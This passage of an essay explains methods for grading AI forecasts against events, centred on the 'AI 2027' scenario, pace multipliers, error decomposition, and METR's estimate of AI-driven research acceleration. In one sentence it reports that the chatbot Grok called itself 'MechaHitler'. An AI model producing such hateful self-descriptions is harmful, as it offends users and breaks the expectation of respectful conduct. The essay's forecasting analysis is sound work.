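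Random choice is more practical for small decisions that an organisation makes repeatedly. An AI company could ask forecasters how much faster research teams would work with a new coding model, then draw lots to decide which teams get it first. That would test part of the claim about AI R&D uplift in *AI 2027*, though it would provide little evidence about a nationwide pause.

For the large decisions, an evaluator can ask for forecasts that include the suspected common cause in the condition. In the invented example, the evaluator would ask separately about a pause after alarming evidence and a pause without it. The answers are 20% and 2%, each half the risk with the same evidence but no pause, which shows the benefit of pausing. This works only if the evaluator has thought of the right common cause, and it makes the conditions rarer. In the example, a pause without alarming evidence has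 a 4% chance, so that forecast would be void 96% of the time.

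## Grading a scenario that is running late

A step that hasn't happened by its forecast date may still happen later, so an evaluator who marks it wrong immediately may have to reverse the mark in a few months. But an evaluator who always waits can never mark any step wrong. The AI Futures Project addressed this by measuring how fast real events were progressing compared with its scenario.

### The pace multiplier

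The *pace multiplier* is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. To find it for one indicator, such as revenue, the evaluator takes the latest real value, looks up when the story reaches that value, and compares the two spans of time:

pace multiplier = months the story took ÷ months reality took

The multiplier is the time an event takes in the scenario divided by the time it takes in reality, both measured from the scenario's publication, which for *AI 2027* was April 2025. If a company in the story reaches some level of revenue after six months and a real company takes eight, the multiplier is 6/8, or 75%.

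The same facts can sound very different when stated as a delay and as a pace. *Checking in on AI-2027*, the outside review from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario. Counting from 1 April, five months of the scenario took six months of real time, a pace of 83%. If "August" meant the start of the month, only four months of the scenario had passed, and the pace was 67%.

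If the delay stays at one month, the story's superhuman coder arrives in April 2027 instead of March. If the pace stays at 83%, it arrives in July 2027, and if the pace stays at 67%, it arrives in February 2028. After six months, nobody could tell which of these dates was right.

### Rescaling the remaining dates

The AI Futures Project describes its method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how the future will go.
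2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the trajectory or going somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate how fast.
4. Make the forecast for the rest correspondingly faster or slower.

In February 2026, the project put the overall pace at about 65%. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing by the pace gives the new dates:

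21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or June 2029

This is the project's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The takeoff also becomes longer, taking about 18 months instead of 12.

If reality kept running at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI progress would still accelerate, because it accelerates in the scenario. Using a constant multiplier means assuming that whatever slowed the early part will slow the later part equally. That is doubtful for *AI 2027*, because its first year is mostly about test scores, money and datacentres, while 2027 is about AI doing the research.

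The project didn't fully accept the assumption either. It expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, so it adjusted its forecasting model until the takeoff fell on the rescaled dates, and then added the slower growth. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model didn't include AI's help with designing better chips, which would make the takeoff earlier.

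### The grade in February 2026

The 65% is an average of very different results.

| Indicator | In the story | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test (SWE-bench Verified) | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Length of coding task AI can do | Depends on the curve used | Grew quickly | 104% or 66% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
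| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Far behind |
| Computing power | Grows quickly | Mostly grew as predicted | Mostly on pace |
| AI R&D uplift | Rises from its April 2025 level | About the level the story started from | Behind |

The size of training runs was the one possible exception in computing power. The project's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. This guess was very uncertain because companies reveal so little about training.

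The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, AI agents that could book a trip had appeared and had struggled to find many users. One doubtful case was the prediction that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer behave as badly as the worst ones of 2023 and 2024. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The case is doubtful because the prediction excluded behaviour that users had asked for, and users had only partly prompted this.

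These verdicts are weaker evidence about pace than the numbers are. A description such as "impressive but unreliable" can fit AI agents for years, so it would probably have seemed on pace whether progress was running at 50% or 100% of the scenario's predicted speed.

### How much the choice of average matters

The project prefers to average by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. Applying each figure to the takeoff in the story shows how much the choice of averaging method matters.

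| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 66% (highest category average) | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

So the same fifteen results are consistent with the takeoff ending any time from mid-2028 to the end of 2029. Anyone who publishes a single percentage should publish this range beside it.

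The result for coding tasks also depends on which curve counts as the forecast. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project graded the horizon at 80% success. Its April 2025 graph contained an error, and real progress ran at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve on that graph. Progress ran at 104% of the pace predicted by a central curve among those from the underlying model that put the superhuman coder in March 2027.

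It is more reasonable to treat the published graph as the forecast than the corrected curve, because readers saw the published graph and because forecasters who may correct their curves afterwards can always find one that makes them look accurate. The corrected curve is better evidence of whether the reasoning was sound. An evaluator should report the figures from both and use the one from the published graph for the forecaster's record.

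### Being wrong about the starting point

AI R&D uplift scored poorly for an unusual reason. After publishing *AI 2027*, the project lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in April 2025. By its new estimates, uplift at the end of 2025 was about what the story had assumed at the beginning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario predicts uplift will rise from 1.20 to 1.40 in a year. A year later, its author estimates that uplift was really 1.05 at the start and is 1.23 now. Measured from the scenario's starting figure of 1.20, uplift has risen by only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted 0.20. By the revised estimates, it rose by 0.18, or 90% of the prediction. The two results differ because the author greatly overestimated uplift at the start, though the predicted rise was nearly right.

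The two errors also affect later dates differently. In its August update, the AI Futures Project treated the part of coding uplift above 1 as growing exponentially, and Kokotajlo's median estimate of its doubling time was five months. If the starting value was half what the author thought and the growth rate was right, uplift reaches every later level five months late. Because the delay stays constant, the pace multiplier rises from 50% after ten months to 75% after twenty and 88% after forty. A low early grade can therefore recover without the growth rate increasing. An evaluator should check the starting values before stretching the whole timeline, which is the wrong correction for this kind of error.

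### The grade in August 2026

By August, the project thought reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the story's speed. It expected an *automated coder* in mid-2027 if the speed was 75%, and in early 2028 if it was 60%. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, which is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

If the February and August grades measured the same thing, progress sped up in 2026. Events had covered about six months of the story by the end of 2025, at 65% of the scenario's pace, and about twelve months by mid-August 2026, at 75% overall. They therefore covered roughly six and a half months of the story in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of 87%.

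But they didn't measure quite the same thing. The project had dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power. It had also stopped grading the Chinese company's computing power, for lack of data, and started estimating uplift separately for public and internal models. Dropping the coding test removed one of the worst results, but dropping computing power removed some good ones, so the net effect is unclear. One reason to prefer newer predictions is that they cover the whole period since April 2025. However, if a grader always drops old predictions, the misses among them disappear from the record. Grading the old list again alongside the new one prevents this.

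The project's largest error was in public attention to AI. That error counts against the scenario, but it doesn't belong in an average used to move the dates for AI capabilities, because AI doesn't improve more slowly when fewer people worry about it.

Kokotajlo noted that the pace method gave nearly the same date for the automated coder as three other methods, which extrapolated coding uplift, revenue and time horizons. This made him slightly more confident, and he moved his forecast one month earlier. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pace grade also includes uplift, revenue and time horizons, so all four methods could be wrong together.

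### Ahead of the story in November 2026

In November, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress changed the grade again. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and from this they concluded that progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of this speedup, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

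Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the increase could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that it was only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

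The difference is large enough to change whether reality is ahead of the scenario or behind it. Uplift in *AI 2027* applies only to the half of progress that comes from algorithms, so an uplift of 3 in January 2027 makes overall progress about twice as fast, and the scenario passes an overall speed of 1.7 times around the turn of the year. By this rough conversion, reality is about two months ahead instead of five. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, the AI-driven figure is 1.3, which the scenario reaches around the middle of 2026, so reality would be several months behind.

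Outsiders can't settle this with the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But the investigators had eleven weeks of unusual access, and Lorica notes they were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Their central estimate deserves more weight than a guess from public test scores, but an evaluator should mark the five-month lead as provisional.

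The November estimate also measures something different from the August grade. The 70–90% is how much of the scenario's progress since April 2025 had actually happened, while the November estimate is how much AI was speeding up research at that moment. Overall progress can therefore be behind the scenario while the current speedup is ahead of it.

The pace multiplier was unlikely to stay constant. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Acceleration alone is compatible with the slow-motion version of *AI 2027*, but it makes any straight-line forecast doubtful.

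In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why the pace could keep changing. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. If computing power grows as before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more help to keep the same pace, so Cotra's rough guess for the speed-up today is ten times.

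On this account, uplift has to keep growing for the pace to stay doubled. The pace rises if uplift grows faster than ideas become harder to find, and falls if it grows more slowly. The multiplier would stay at 65%, 75% or any other value only by coincidence.

### What the verdicts along the way assumed

In just over a year, people declared the scenario vindicated, postponed and back on schedule. Most of these verdicts depended on an assumption about how fast AI would progress in the future.

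The best-known declaration came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he responded to Kokotajlo's longer timelines by saying that AGI was not coming in 2027 or during President Trump's second term. He added that even Kokotajlo now thought it probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

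Marcus was right that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast and that many readers had treated the scenario as more certain than it was. But a later median doesn't rule out 2027, and Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario, so part of the apparent postponement predated it. Marcus also treated a year of slower progress as if the delay could not shrink. Marcus's own prediction remains open until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

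Kokotajlo and Lifland soon moved their medians for the automated coder in the other direction.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the spring changes in its timelines mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. His timeline therefore changed because of both a faster trend and a lower requirement, and a grader should record these separately.

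In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Their dates depended heavily on how the pace changed next. A simple extrapolation in which automation caused no further acceleration gave July or September 2027. Their full model, which included further automation and usually assumed more capable AI to begin with, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only runs that matched the 1.7 estimate. Also requiring runs to match a smaller speed-up in May made the predictions later.

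In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, agreed with the direction of this update but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He warned that small differences in acceleration can move the dates a great deal, and advised against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 and against plans that require more time. Following this advice is a better use of the November evidence than replacing "postponed" with "on schedule".

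### Is it late or wrong?

If *AI 2027* is merely late, its steps should still happen in the same order. Checking the order is useful only for steps that depend on one another, because unrelated steps can switch places without contradicting the scenario. The evaluator also has to rescale the dates before calling a step missing. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a step from the middle of 2026, such as China's national AI push, isn't due until about December 2026, and at 65% it isn't due until March 2027. August was therefore too early to count the push as a failure. But if AI-driven acceleration has already reached the level the scenario gives for early 2027 and the push still hasn't happened, the steps are out of order, and a uniform delay no longer explains the missing push.

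If a scenario is only running late, its indicators should also all have about the same multiplier. When five indicators are all at 65% of the predicted pace, rescaling the timeline makes sense. When three are at 100% and two are near zero, the average is almost the same, but later steps that depend on the two slow indicators may never happen. The February results looked more like the second case, because revenue and computing power kept up while uplift, which drives the later events, was behind. A fair verdict in February would have been that the scenario was on pace for investment but doubtful for its central mechanism. The November estimate is a reason to be less doubtful about the mechanism.

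Measures can agree with one another without measuring what the scenario depends on. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons in *AI 2027* with data on how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's horizons were more than 100 times as long as those in real work. If horizons double every four months, a gap that size equals more than two years of progress.

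However, this isn't necessarily a two-year delay, because the forecast was about METR's tests, and horizons in messy real work may always have been much shorter. In that case, the growth rate is what matters. The stronger part of the argument is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the story predicts. Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so Naam and METR could both be right about different companies. The result is a good reason to grade time horizons on tests and in real work separately.

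The forecaster should set a limit in advance on how late a scenario can run before it counts as wrong. Otherwise, its pace could fall from 65% to 40% and then 20%, and the scenario would still count as late. For example, the forecaster could agree to count the scenario as wrong if its pace falls below 50%, which would require the superhuman coder to arrive by February 2029. The forecaster should also say whether time spent in a deliberate pause in AI development counts toward the limit. AI Futures Project decided in August that its new forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a long pause would make them void rather than late. The project shouldn't apply that condition to the original scenario without saying so.

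Forecasters who give a range of dates have already set a kind of limit. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues each gave a date by which they thought the automated coder was 90% likely to exist. Kokotajlo's was April 2030, Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070. If there is no automated coder by May 2030, and nobody has slowed development, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about something he considered 90% likely. Lifland's date is too far off to wait for, so an evaluator has to compare his probabilities for earlier years with a rival's.

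### Scoring the event and its timing separately

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with storms. Suppose a forecaster predicts a storm from 3 to 6 pm, but it lasts from 6 to 9 pm. A grader who checks each period separately marks the forecast wrong twice, once for the storm predicted at 3 and once for the storm missed at 6. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. The same grader would mark a forecast of a dry day wrong only once, even though it was less useful to anyone planning an evening outdoors.

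The same thing can happen with a scenario. Suppose an author predicts that AI will code better than the best humans in 2027, a sceptic predicts that this won't happen by the end of 2030, and it happens in 2028.

| Question | Answer | Author | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it happen during 2027? | No | Wrong | Right |
| Does it happen during 2028? | Yes | Wrong | Right about nothing: wrong |
| Does it happen during 2029 or 2030? | No | Right | Right |
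| Has it happened by the end of 2027? | No | Wrong | Right |
| Has it happened by the end of 2028? | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Has it happened by the end of 2029? | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Has it happened by the end of 2030? | Yes | Right | Wrong |

On the "during" questions, the author makes two errors and the sceptic makes one. On the "by the end of" questions, the author makes one error and the sceptic makes three, because this wording penalises a forecast that is off by a year less than a forecast that the event will never happen.

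If a forecast gives probabilities, the grader can apply the squared penalty from the previous section to each "by the end of" question and add up the results. Meteorologists call this the *ranked probability score*. It penalises a forecast only lightly when the event comes a little late, but heavily when the forecast is far off. The invented forecast from the first section gave the event a 36% chance by the end of 2027, 54% by 2028, 66% by 2029 and 74% by 2030. If the event happens in 2028, the total penalty is 0.52, while a sceptic who gave 2%, 4%, 7% and 10% gets 2.60. If it still hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the penalties are 1.40 for the first forecaster and 0.02 for the sceptic.

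The choice of years affects the total, so the grader should fix them before the outcome is known. It also helps to publish, beside the score, whether the event happened before the agreed limit and how early or late it was. Meteorologists similarly count a storm as a hit if it falls within a set window and report the timing error separately. For an AI scenario, the timing error can matter as much as whether the event met the limit, because a government that needs two years to prepare for a superhuman coder can't treat a forecast that is two years off as nearly right.

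## Testing the causal mechanism with the inputs that actually occurred

A scenario can run late because its author misunderstood how AI progress works, or because the author understood this well but expected companies to buy more computing power than they did. The pace multiplier may be the same in both cases, but only the first is a reason to doubt the causal story. To tell them apart, an evaluator can do a *rerun with actual inputs*, which means putting the inputs that actually occurred, such as the computing power companies bought, into the forecaster's model and checking whether it then predicts the progress that occurred.

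### Dividing the error

1. Freeze the model as the forecaster published it, with every setting unchanged.
2. Replace the inputs the forecaster assumed with the ones that occurred.
3. Recompute the outcome.
4. Compare the result with the original forecast and with reality.

The total error then splits into two parts:

input error = original forecast − rerun

mechanism error = rerun − actual outcome

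In a hypothetical example, a scenario forecasts that training compute will grow 100-fold in three years. Its model adds 15 points on a capability scale for each tenfold increase, so it predicts a 30-point gain. Compute actually grows tenfold, and capability rises by 14 points.

| | Growth in computing power | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 100-fold | 30 |
| Rerun with actual inputs | 10-fold | 15 |
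| What happened | 10-fold | 14 |

The forecast was off by 16 points, of which 15 are input error and 1 is mechanism error. The author badly misjudged investment but predicted its effect on capability almost exactly. If computing power had grown 100-fold and capability had still risen by only 14 points, the total error would have been the same, but all of it would have been mechanism error.

The two errors can also cancel out. If computing power grows tenfold and capability rises by 30 points, the forecast matches the outcome even though the input error is +15 and the mechanism error is −15. An evaluator who checked only the outcome would trust a model that was wrong by half.

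The forecast was still wrong even if the error in the mechanism was small. Someone who planned for a 30-point gain got bad advice, and a scenario that forecast computing power should be judged on that forecast too. The rerun is mainly useful for finding what to fix. Here, the author should keep the estimate of 15 points per tenfold increase in computing power and find a better forecast of chip purchases.

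The evaluator should substitute real values only for inputs that come from outside the mechanism. In *AI 2027*, for example, AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Replacing the scenario's AI R&D uplift with the real figure would correct the part that most needs testing and make the mechanism look more accurate than it is. Computing power is harder to classify, because companies buy more chips when their AI improves.

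### Several inputs at once

Two economic forecasts show how much inputs can matter. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula, which multiplies four numbers, and got a result about ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side.

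| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Suppose productivity rises by 1% over the decade, and economists find that the real inputs were close to Aghion and Bunel's. With those inputs, the formula predicts almost 7%. Acemoglu's forecast would then have been close only because his low estimates of the inputs offset the formula's error.

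When the evaluator replaces several inputs, the share of the error attributed to each can depend on the order. For example, raising the exposed share of GDP from Acemoglu's figure to 60% adds 1.3 percentage points if it is changed first and 4.6 if it is changed last. If the formula only multiplies its inputs, the evaluator can avoid this problem by using logarithms, and the exposed share then accounts for about 47% of the gap in any order. For more complicated models, the evaluator should try several orders and publish the range.

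### When a good match is an accident

A rerun can also make a wrong mechanism look right. In the invented example, the model was off by only one point after the correction. But suppose better training methods, which the model leaves out, produced 8 of the 14 points. Computing power would then have produced only 6, less than half of the 15 assigned to it in the model.

The mistake would show up later if computing power grew tenfold again and nobody found better methods. The model would predict another 15-point rise, but capability would rise by only 6. An omitted cause can also make a good model look bad. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds 15 points but a new safety rule removes 8, the rerun's prediction will be 8 points too high, even though the model was right about computing power.

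One match after the fact is therefore modest evidence. The evidence is stronger if the model also matches results from companies or periods in which computing power grew at different rates. The evaluator can also look for cases without the suspected extra cause, such as a company that bought the chips but used the old training methods.

### Climate, budgets and interest rates

Climate scientists have tested old forecasts this way. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed, and found that ten were consistent with observations. Each projection relied on a forecast of emissions, which could be wrong even if the climate model was right. When the comparison accounted for the difference between forecast and actual emissions, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

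The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and his co-authors published in 1988, which overestimated warming by about 50%. Most of the error came from the inputs. Greenhouse gases such as methane and the chlorofluorocarbons used in refrigerators increased more slowly than in the scenario, partly because countries agreed to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons.

Hausfather and colleagues tested the old models without rerunning them. They divided the warming in each projection by its change in *forcing*, the effect of greenhouse gases and other outside influences on the Earth's energy balance, and compared this ratio with the observed one. An evaluator can do the same for AI when nobody can run the original model. In the invented example, the evaluator would compare the predicted 15 points per tenfold increase in computing power with the observed 14. The shortcut works when the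 outcome is roughly proportional to the input, which is less likely once AI starts to speed up its own development.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for Congress, has a similar problem because it has to assume that current laws will mostly stay in force. *An Evaluation of CBO's Past Deficit and Debt Projections* (2019) therefore removes the estimated effects of later legislation before measuring the CBO's errors. These effects can be very large. In January 2001, the CBO projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over ten years, but the government ran deficits of about $6 trillion. The CBO later attributed most of the difference to new laws, including tax cuts and spending increases, rather than to mistakes about the economy.

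However, dividing the error this way depends on an estimate of what the changed input did. The CBO can't observe a tax cut's effect on the deficit, so it has to rely on estimates, usually the ones that analysts made when Congress passed the law. If they underestimated the cost of a tax cut by $100 billion, the CBO wrongly attributes that $100 billion of error to its economic forecasting.

Central bank staff sometimes forecast inflation for an interest rate path that they don't expect the bank to follow. Suppose they forecast 4% inflation if rates stay at 3%. The bank then raises rates, as everyone expected, and inflation is 2.5%. Economists often test forecasts by checking whether information available at the time could have predicted the errors. This forecast would fail that test because the rate rise was predictable, but the staff may have been right about what would happen at 3%.

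Faust and Wright (2008), in *Efficient Forecast Tests for Conditional Policy Forecasts*, developed tests that account for the gap between the assumed policy path and the expected one. AI forecasts raise the same issue when they assume that governments won't slow development. If a slowdown does happen, the evaluator needs an estimate of how much it delayed progress to correct for it. Taking that estimate from the model under test would make the argument circular.

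### titotal's critique of the original model

*AI 2027* came with a timelines model that outsiders could run and inspect, so they could look for errors in the mechanism without waiting for events. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main targets was a curve for AI's time horizon in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

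If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 45 months, because 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, almost regardless of its starting value.

| Doublings needed | At a constant 4.5 months each | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
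| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 | 180 months | 44 months |

An AI that starts with a horizon a thousand times shorter needs ten more doublings. That delays the result by almost four years on the constant curve and by about ten months on the accelerating one. A rerun with the true starting horizon would therefore barely change the forecast. The forecast depends mostly on the shape of the curve, and titotal argued that too little evidence had been given for that shape.

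*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says its authors never asked anyone to trust the model completely. It argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone, and that their model was still one of the best available. titotal had instead recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI.

The reply is a fair defence of building a model, but it doesn't justify the curve. Lifland had already put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's, partly because the model might rest on confused reasoning or leave something out. He agreed with some of the criticisms, and by July 2025 he had moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model as one reason. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed the disagreement over how sharply the time horizon curve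 should bend among the method's "huge weaknesses", because different answers give vastly different dates.

Faster AI progress in 2026 doesn't prove the authors right, because titotal's point was about how well the evidence available in 2025 supported the curve. Also, if progress sped up because AI was doing research, that would be a different mechanism from a time horizon that doubles faster simply because it is already long.

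### A new model and its surprise

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers the route from today's AI to superintelligence. In the first stage, AI takes over more and more coding until it can do all of it. In the second, it acquires *research taste*, the judgement to choose good research directions and experiments. In the third, automated research drives progress toward superintelligence. The inputs include computing power and the number of human researchers. The forecasters also have to estimate settings such as how quickly research taste improves.

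The forecasters are unsure of these settings, so they run the model many times with different values. Each run simulates one possible future, and the model's probability that an event happens by a given date is the share of runs in which it does. Anyone can enter their own values on the project's website, so the model meets the first requirement for a rerun.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In August 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's report on Anthropic implied a speedup of at least that size, which counts against the new model's assumption.

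The 4% figure makes the result look somewhat more surprising than it is. It is the probability that the true speed-up would be at least 1.7, but METR's figure is only a rough estimate of the true speed-up. Suppose METR would report at least 1.7 in 80% of cases where the true speed-up is that high and in 15% of cases where it is lower. The chance of such a report would then be 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.15, or about 18%. These error rates are invented, but they show why an evaluator should check the measurement before discarding the model.

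The original scenario did better on this number than the newer model that replaced its own. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, explains that the team roughly reproduced the trends of *AI 2027* in the newer model and found that progress reached 1.7 times its historical speed around April 2027. They based their claim of a five-month lead on this result. The rougher conversion in the previous section put the same point around the turn of the year. The difference is likely due in part to the newer model including the time companies need to train a new AI before they benefit from better algorithms. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on a mechanism that the team added after publishing the scenario.

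### Keeping only the runs that match

A strict rerun would take the August model, enter the computing power and staff that Anthropic actually had by November, and check whether 1.7 was still so unlikely. Lifland and colleagues instead asked what the model predicts if the surprising estimate is true. They kept the model's structure and settings and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the estimate.

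The February 2027 median for a superhuman AI researcher comes from the runs that remained. It moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, since the part above 1 more than triples, from 0.2 to 0.7. But the runs that had to match only the November figure of 1.7 were typically growing even faster.

The team's simpler methods mostly gave later dates. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating how much faster employees said they worked gave mid-2028. Neither extrapolation includes the speedup from further automation, but employees may also exaggerate how much AI helps them.

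Filtering is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it can't show that the mechanism is right. Fewer than 4% of the runs under Kokotajlo's settings had reached 1.7, so the new forecast comes from combinations of settings the team had considered very unlikely. If the model failed because it leaves out a cause of the acceleration, the filter will select runs that reach 1.7 through other causes.

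An evaluator can separately check some consequences of the filtered runs. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. In August, Halstead had mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. This is encouraging evidence for the filtered model, though researchers often have to choose a direction without such answers.

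### What went wrong in the model

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's settings and its structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates involved coding in the period shortly before AI can do all of it. They also inferred that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had recently been multiplying uplift by a larger factor than before. If so, a model that assumes a constant factor would have predicted too little uplift even with the right ECI scores.

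The inputs could also be at fault. In August, Halstead had warned that the model's input data were rough and hadn't been updated since December, and that he now expected more spending on AI. An evaluator would have to correct those figures before blaming the mechanism.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links that can fail separately: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back research later. The third may be stronger too, since some of the recent speed-up came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good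 answers.

These links are competing explanations for the same acceleration. Davidson points out that someone who doubts that AI labour caused it should think that research effort produces more progress than expected. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the total speed-up alone which link in the model was wrong.

The economics writer Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the accounts of the acceleration neglect computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that if experimental computing power grew to twice its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI.

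In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the relationship is:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If AI made research labour four times as productive and the company also quadrupled its research computing power, software progress would be four times as fast. Labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and computing power alone 1.9 times. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and computing power for 45%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's 80% to under 50% once the extra computing power is included.

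An omitted cause like this can make a mechanism look better than it is. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts. A company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more chips, but it may not be able to get more. If Anthropic bought the chips because of AI's help, AI also indirectly caused part of the second effect. That part belongs in an explanation of why progress sped up, but not in a forecast of how fast AI could improve without more chips.

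Tadepalli also tried different values in Greenblatt's model for how much AI speeds up researchers. If AI makes them seven times as fast, the model gives an overall speed-up of about 1.6, close to the estimate from METR's report. But a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would give up only about 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that researchers are 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

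The same mechanism predicts a dramatic or a slight acceleration, depending on an input that nobody has measured well. The survey figure is probably too low for this purpose, since it compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, and it comes from a different company. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

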